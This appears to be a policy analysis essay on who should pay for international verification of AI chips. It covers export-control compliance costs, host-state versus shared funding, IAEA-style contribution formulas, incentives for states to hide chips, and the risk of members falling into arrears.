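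Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a "significant new compliance burden" for companies across the industry. We don't have an official estimate of the cost, but it will depend more on the number of customers than on the number of chips. If an ownership check takes ten hours at $100 an hour, each customer adds $1,000. An operator that rents 100,000 chips to one AI developer would then spend one cent per chip, while one that rents 1,000 chips to 300 startups would spend $300,000, or $300 per chip. The difference could be smaller, because a large developer may have customers of its own to investigate. Renting to a company that trains models for a Chinese firm can also count toward the limit.

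The burden will also fall unevenly between countries. The new license requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia, exempts recipients owned by US-headquartered companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers to these recipients only have to send BIS a monthly report listing the chips, their TPP and the companies involved. A Malaysian operator could therefore wait for a license while an American competitor nearby receives the same chips without one. The data-center rule also does not apply to chips inside the United States. If customers can rent there instead, foreign operators will find it hard to pass on the cost of the checks.

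BIS may not have the authority to regulate rented computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to tell companies that export rules did not cover this service. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it the power to restrict remote access, but Congress has not passed it. Nvidia says it would support legislation to authorize the new rules, according to Moran. The requirements on suppliers at the time of sale concern the export of a physical chip, so they look safer from a legal challenge than the requirement that operators get a license to keep serving existing customers.

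Most of the rule is about who uses the chips, but one exception depends on what the chips compute. A data center may exceed the limit without a license if it provides computing power only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online store, and the supplier files a report with BIS. A report costs very little, but it cannot show that nobody used the same chips to train a chatbot. Checking that would require the logs, monitoring equipment and specialist inspectors that account for most of a treaty's cost.

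## Making host states pay, or sharing the bill internationally

A government can make operators pay for inspections by its own agency, but an inspectorate created by treaty cannot tax anyone, so governments would have to fund it. Each host state could pay for the checks on its own territory, or all the governments could contribute to a common budget.

### Why the host might pay

A host state gains jobs, investment and taxes from its data centers. Suppose a Gulf state hosts 300,000 AI chips at three large sites. If each chip earns an average of $7 an hour, as in the Carnegie model, they bring in about $18.4 billion a year, and a 1% tax on that revenue would raise $184 million. At the per-chip costs estimated earlier, checking where these chips are would cost $1 million to $7 million a year. Also checking what they compute would bring the total to between $17 million and $125 million, which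 the tax would still cover. If each chip earned only $2 an hour, the tax would raise about $53 million, which is more than enough for location checks but might not be enough for both.

The host state also has powers that foreign inspectors lack. It issues the visas, its police can open a locked building, and its courts can fine an operator that hides chips. If it had to pay for every extra visit, it would have a reason to use those powers and make operators keep their records in order.

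The Chemical Weapons Convention is a rough precedent for making host states pay. A state that owns chemical weapons pays to destroy them, and normally also pays for the inspections of their storage and destruction. Most data centers, however, belong to companies, many of them foreign, rather than to the host state.

### The trouble with charging hosts

If the owners and customers are foreign, most of the profit leaves the country. A host state that waived taxes to attract the data center may earn little from it.

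Poorer countries with few chips would pay the most per chip, because even a small regulator has fixed costs. Ten officials at $100,000 each cost $1 million a year. That is about $3 per chip for the Gulf state with 300,000 chips, but $200 per chip for a country with 5,000.

Hosts also compete for data centers. If one country passed the cost of checking both location and use on to operators and its neighbor did not, the owner of a data center with 100,000 chips could save up to $41.5 million a year by choosing the neighbor. If only location were checked, the saving would be at most about $2.5 million a year, too little to influence many decisions. A treaty could require every host to charge the same fee, though a host could quietly return the money through tax breaks.

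A host that pays inspectors directly could also pay them late, or cut their budget after an unfavorable report. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more truthfully under rules that included random assignment and payment from a central pool. Hosts could similarly pay into a fund a year in advance and let the inspectorate choose its teams. They would still have other leverage, such as control over inspectors' visas.

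### What each state pays at home

Host states will have expenses of their own even if someone else funds the inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that sets out the duties that would create these expenses. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants to stop companies from building AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22.

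Under the draft, each state would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared building. It would then have to update its register of these clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many organizations much smaller than cloud companies.

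Large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared building and use them remotely. An owner with 1,000 chips that could each earn $2 an hour would lose about $670,000 in rental income if the move took two weeks. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes. The government would have to compensate owners, so taxpayers would bear part of the cost.

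The draft divides the work like this:

| Work | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, moving and registering chips | Each state | Not specified; presumably the state or the owners |
| An agency to deter and punish banned research | Each state | Not specified; presumably the state |
| Coordinating inspections, collecting registers, developing methods | A shared technical body | The United States and China at first |
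| Separate American and Chinese checks, including intelligence work | The United States and China | Not specified; presumably each pays for its own |

The articles that give states these duties do not mention the cost, so a poorer host could owe nothing to the shared budget and still face a large bill at home. States could create a separate fund to help such hosts set up their registers, which would also give inspectors better records.

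### What the treaty proposals say about money

Under the draft, the shared budget would be "funded by assessed contributions of members of the Executive Council". This council would run the agreement, and the United States and China would be its only members at first. They would choose the formula for dividing the bill and could add members later.

Charging only council members keeps the negotiation simple and spares poorer states the expense. But the council could adopt a budget only by consensus, so either country could block it, and a dispute over another part of the treaty could hold up inspectors' salaries.

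The shared body would also coordinate much of the monitoring rather than do it all itself. For example, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s could reach 10^22 operations in about a week, so there might be thousands of these runs. If 10,000 approvals a year each took one American and one Chinese inspector two days, at $1,200 per person per day, they would cost $48 million a year. The two countries could pay most of that from their national budgets rather than the shared one.

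Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency that would certify each country's rules for frontier AI. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips, which gives states a reason to join. The proposal could be extended so that the agency also suspends the certificates of members that stop paying. Suspension would be a serious threat to a Gulf host that imports all its chips, but not to the United States, whose companies design most of the world's advanced chips.

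Belfield's agency could cost much more because it would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, similarly combines inspections with promoting nuclear technology, and developing countries defend the promotion because it helps them. The G77 (2026), a group of developing countries, called for the IAEA's regular budget to reflect the "equal importance" of its three official purposes, one of which is promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Verification takes up 39% of the IAEA's operating budget. If an AI agency divided its budget the same way, spending $100 million on verification would require a total budget of about $255 million.

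Harack and colleagues leave the cost of their verification scheme open, but their analysis gives some support to a common fund. They think agreements to pool resources for a shared goal can already be verified, because the institutions managing the resources normally give members enough information to show that nobody is misusing them. Their scheme would also need a data center that both the United States and China trust. Neither country could own it outright, so they would have to share at least this cost.

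### The nuclear inspectorate as a yardstick

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and calls these checks safeguards. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, including €171.4 million in operating funds for verification, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). A small amount for equipment and buildings brings the total that members owe for safeguards to €172.4 million. The agency bills part of this total in dollars, counting one dollar as one euro. At a more realistic rate of $1.10 to the euro, the total is about $187 million.

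That falls within the earlier estimate of $32 million to $245 million for checking the location of ten million AI chips. Checking both location and use would cost about 3 to 22 times as much as nuclear safeguards.

The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at an average of about €57,000 each. This is roughly three times the $20,000 assumed for a cautious visit to a data center. The comparison is not quite fair, since the IAEA's money also pays for cameras, sensors and tens of thousands of seals. But an international inspectorate could easily have higher overheads than a private auditor, and if each visit cost as much as an IAEA activity, 8,400 visits a year would come to more than $500 million instead of $168 million.

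Two other bodies are partly comparable. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has around 100 inspectors and an annual budget of €83 million. The organization that monitors for nuclear tests has a network of 337 facilities, which makes it a better model for permanent equipment than for visiting inspectors.

The IAEA expects much more nuclear material and many more facilities to come under its checks, but its members agreed to keep its 2026 budget at the 2025 level, with no adjustment for inflation. This left it 3.8% a year short of what it needed to keep pace with prices. Five years at that rate would cut the budget's purchasing power by 17%. An AI inspectorate with a frozen budget would fall behind much faster if the number of chips doubled in those five years.

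### How the IAEA divides its bill

The IAEA bases its members' contributions on the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget, which mainly reflects the size of each country's economy. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) proposes the rates for 2026. The largest contributor pays a base rate of 25%, compared with 22% at the UN, and the 21 smallest contributors pay 0.001% each, the same as at the UN. The IAEA multiplies every other member's UN rate by about 0.962 so that the total comes to 100%.

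For decades many countries paid less than their base rate toward safeguards inspections, a discount the IAEA calls shielding. The agency has been phasing it out since 2006, but one group of countries still pays only 88% of its base rate, and a group of 32 others makes up the difference. A country with a base rate of 0.001% would pay about €1,700 toward safeguards at the full rate, or €1,500 with the discount.

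This formula does not depend on how much nuclear material a country has or how often inspectors visit. Member states in effect treat safeguards as protection for everyone and charge mostly by ability to pay. The same reasoning could apply to AI, since a country with no chips could still suffer if another country broke an agreement. Fewer people might accept that reasoning if the main beneficiaries of AI were a handful of companies in two countries.

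### Three ways to split $100 million

Suppose a common budget of $100 million a year pays for checking the location of ten million AI chips, but not what they compute. The members include the United States, China, the Gulf state with 300,000 chips, and a country with only one cluster of 100 chips.

Macao News' *The UN is on the verge of financial collapse* gives the United States' UN rate as 22%. A reasonable estimate for China is about 20%. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) puts the combined American and Chinese share of the IAEA's budget at 45%, and the largest contributor's base rate is 25%. The Gulf state's 0.6% is an assumption, and the country with 100 chips pays the UN minimum of 0.001%.

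*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that about 75% of the computing power in its sample was in the United States and 15% in China in early 2025. The sample covers only part of the world's AI chips, so the true shares could be quite different. The Gulf state's 300,000 chips are 3% of the total.

The inspection hours depend on where the chips are. As in the earlier budget, half the chips are at 50 large sites, which inspectors visit monthly, and half are at 1,000 small sites, which they visit nearly eight times a year on average. In this invented distribution, the United States has 42 large sites and 660 small ones, China has two large and 260 small, and the Gulf state has three large. The country with 100 chips gets one visit a year. Every visit takes the same number of hours.

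| Payer | UN scale | Share of computing power | Inspection hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $22 million | $75 million | $67.3 million |
| China | $20 million | $15 million | $24.4 million |
| Gulf state | $0.6 million | $3 million | $0.4 million |
| Country with 100 chips | $1,000 | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| All other members | $57.4 million | $7 million | $7.9 million |

The United States would pay $53 million a year less under the UN scale than under a charge based on computing power. China would prefer the charge based on computing power, and the Gulf state would do best with a charge based on inspection hours, because all its chips are in three buildings. Under the UN scale, other countries would pay more than half of the bill even though they have only 7% of the chips.

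Charging by inspection hours would encourage countries to put their chips in fewer buildings, which would make the chips easier to monitor. It would also give governments a reason to keep visits short and object to extra ones. The country with 100 chips would pay $120 per chip, so a sensible formula would include a free allowance for very small hosts.

The choice of formula would matter even more if only the United States and China paid, which is how the draft treaty proposes to start. The United States would pay $52 million of the $100 million if the bill were split in proportion to UN rates, $73 million if it were split by inspection hours and $83 million if it were split by computing power. The two countries would have to agree on one of these formulas, or on a compromise, before the inspectorate could hire anyone.

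The UN scale also has no rate for Taiwan, which is not a UN member but makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying this arrangement. A similar agreement could set a separate contribution for Taiwan.

### Bills that reward hidden chips

If members pay according to the computing power they declare, each of them can lower its bill by declaring less. Let B be the budget, D the number of chips that all members declare, and s the share of those chips that belong to one state. The state pays B × s. When it hides one chip, it saves approximately:

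(B / D) × (1 − s)

In the example, a state would save less than the average charge of $10 for each chip it hid, because hiding chips raises the charge on those it still declares. The United States, with 75% of the chips, would save only $2.50 per hidden chip, China about $8.50 and the Gulf state $9.70. If China hid 500,000 of its 1.5 million chips, its bill would fall from $15 million to $10.5 million and the other members would pay the difference.

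Saving $9 is a poor reason to hide a $50,000 chip. Even if the budget also covered checks on use, at $415 per chip, China would save only about $350 for each chip it hid. A state with a secret AI project would hide its chips whatever the fee, to avoid the inspectors. The fee matters more in doubtful cases, such as old chips in storage or clusters close to the size limit, where an official could choose the cheaper interpretation without planning to cheat.

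Factory and shipping records would remove much of this choice. The inspectorate could bill each country for the chips that manufacturers had sent there, minus any that inspectors had seen exported or destroyed. The draft treaty counts broken chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Although this rule is not meant for billing, applying it there would prevent a government from reducing its bill by reporting that chips had failed.

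These records would also help against smuggling. If smugglers moved chips from Malaysia to China, Malaysia would keep receiving the bill until it reported them missing, which would give it a reason to look for them. But the method works poorly for chips already sold through several resellers, and it would cover chips made in China only if China let inspectors monitor its factories.

Members could also base half of the bill on computing power and half on the UN scale. The United States would pay $48.5 million, China $17.5 million and the Gulf state $1.8 million. This would halve the reward for hiding a chip, and it might be easier to agree on than either formula alone.

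Fines look less promising because the inspectorate would have to collect them from a government that had just broken the agreement. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine for China's 500,000 hidden chips would have to exceed about $45 million for each year of savings, an amount China could afford.

Giving countries a reason to declare their chips would be more effective. For example, a country could be allowed new chips only if its register matched the shipping records. Most importers would lose far more from being denied chips than from paying a $10 fee, but the rule would have little effect on a country with its own chip factories.

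### Why the United States and China might each pay their own inspectors

Rival states have usually preferred to check each other directly. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 (95%) relied on the parties inspecting each other. In agreements among more than two states, 53% of mechanisms did, while 26% used a body created by the treaty and 21% used an existing outside body.

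The 58 cases are not 58 separate decisions, because one treaty can contain several mechanisms, and many cases presumably come from the same few treaties between Washington and Moscow. They still suggest what two rivals would find natural. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. A team of 30 would cost $7.5 million a year today at the $250,000 per person assumed earlier for data-center inspectors.

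Each government trusts its own inspectors, gives them its own secret intelligence, and can increase their budget without asking its rival. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to want independent checks, so their draft includes these alongside the shared technical body.

If each country paid for its own inspectors, the one with fewer data centers would pay more. In the example above, China would pay for 471 visits a month to American sites, while the United States would pay for 171 visits to Chinese ones. At $20,000 each, the visits would cost China about $113 million a year and the United States about $41 million. China would pay 73% of the total, although it has 15% of the world's AI chips. It might respond by checking fewer American sites, or by asking the United States to pay for its inspectors' travel and housing while they are there.

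This arrangement would also become impractical with more members. Two countries need two inspection programs, one in each direction, but ten countries that all inspected each other would need 90. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral body solves this coordination problem and that its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. A state that suspects a violation can request a special check called a challenge inspection. Outside bodies and those created by treaty carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections in the data.

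Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight and preparing an international inspectorate for later. Funding could follow the same order, with the United States and China each paying their own inspectors and splitting the cost of the trusted data center, then adding a common fund when other countries joined. Until then, a Gulf host state might have to admit two foreign teams to the same building and pay its own staff to escort both.

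### When a large member does not pay

An international inspectorate can run short of money when its members don't pay on time. In May 2026, members owed the IAEA €124.2 million, nearly a third of what it had billed for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026). A month later, the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August. The European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) says that more than half of the members had not paid their contributions, including some of those that owed the most. The Korea Times reports that the United States and China have increasingly failed to pay on time.

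The chemical weapons inspectorate was missing about €21 million in November, a quarter of its budget, largely because the United States had not paid. It might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Reuters, 2026).

Governments may fall behind on payments even when they say the work matters. Stricker (2026) points out in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had described two of these agencies as directly advancing US national security. A large contributor may also withhold money to gain leverage. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in August that he did not find it "illogical" for the United States to hold back money from a United Nations it was unhappy with, although its dues were an obligation, according to the Russian state news agency TASS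 (*UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*).

The formula for dividing the bill determines how much money the inspectorate would lose if one country stopped paying. If the United States stopped, the $100 million inspectorate would lose $22 million a year under the UN scale but $75 million if members paid according to their computing power. It would still have to inspect American data centers. Charging the biggest users of AI chips the most would therefore also make the inspectorate most dependent on one government.

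A cap on the largest contribution would reduce this dependence but shift the cost to others. If the United States paid no more than 25% and the remaining $75 million were split among the other states in proportion to their computing power, China's bill would rise from $15 million to $45 million and the Gulf state's from $3 million to $9 million. China would probably not accept a bill nearly twice the American one when it has a fifth as many chips.

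Losing a vote is a weak penalty for a large contributor. IAEA members can lose their voting rights when they are more than two years behind on their dues. By then, an inspectorate that relied on the United States for 75% of its budget would be short $150 million. In a council with two members, suspending one would leave the other in sole control, so neither country would agree to the rule.

A reserve would give members time to settle a dispute. The inspectorate would need a reserve of $22 million under the UN scale, or $75 million under the formula based on computing power, to cover a year without American money. The reserve has to be held in cash that members cannot easily reclaim. The United Nations began 2026 without such a reserve, as Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* reports. UN rules also require the organization to credit unspent money to members, even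 when it never received some of that money. An AI inspectorate should return only money that it has received and does not need.

Withdrawal differs from arrears because it reduces the inspectors' work as well as their income. If the United States left the agreement in the example, inspectors would lose access to 75% of the chips and make two-thirds fewer visits. Under the UN scale, they would lose only 22% of their income and might have money to spare, but China would have little reason to keep accepting inspections. The draft treaty would deny chips to countries outside the agreement. That threat might keep a Gulf host from leaving, but it would be much harder to use against the United States.

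An endowment could protect the inspectors from yearly budget disputes. At a return of 4% after inflation, $2.5 billion would provide $100 million a year indefinitely. That is about 0.3% of the $725 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026. But the parties would have to raise the money before the inspectorate had shown that it worked, and hold it where no single government could freeze it. Covering the high estimate of $4.2 billion a year for monitoring location and use would require an endowment of about $104 billion. A full treaty system would therefore almost certainly still depend on yearly payments.
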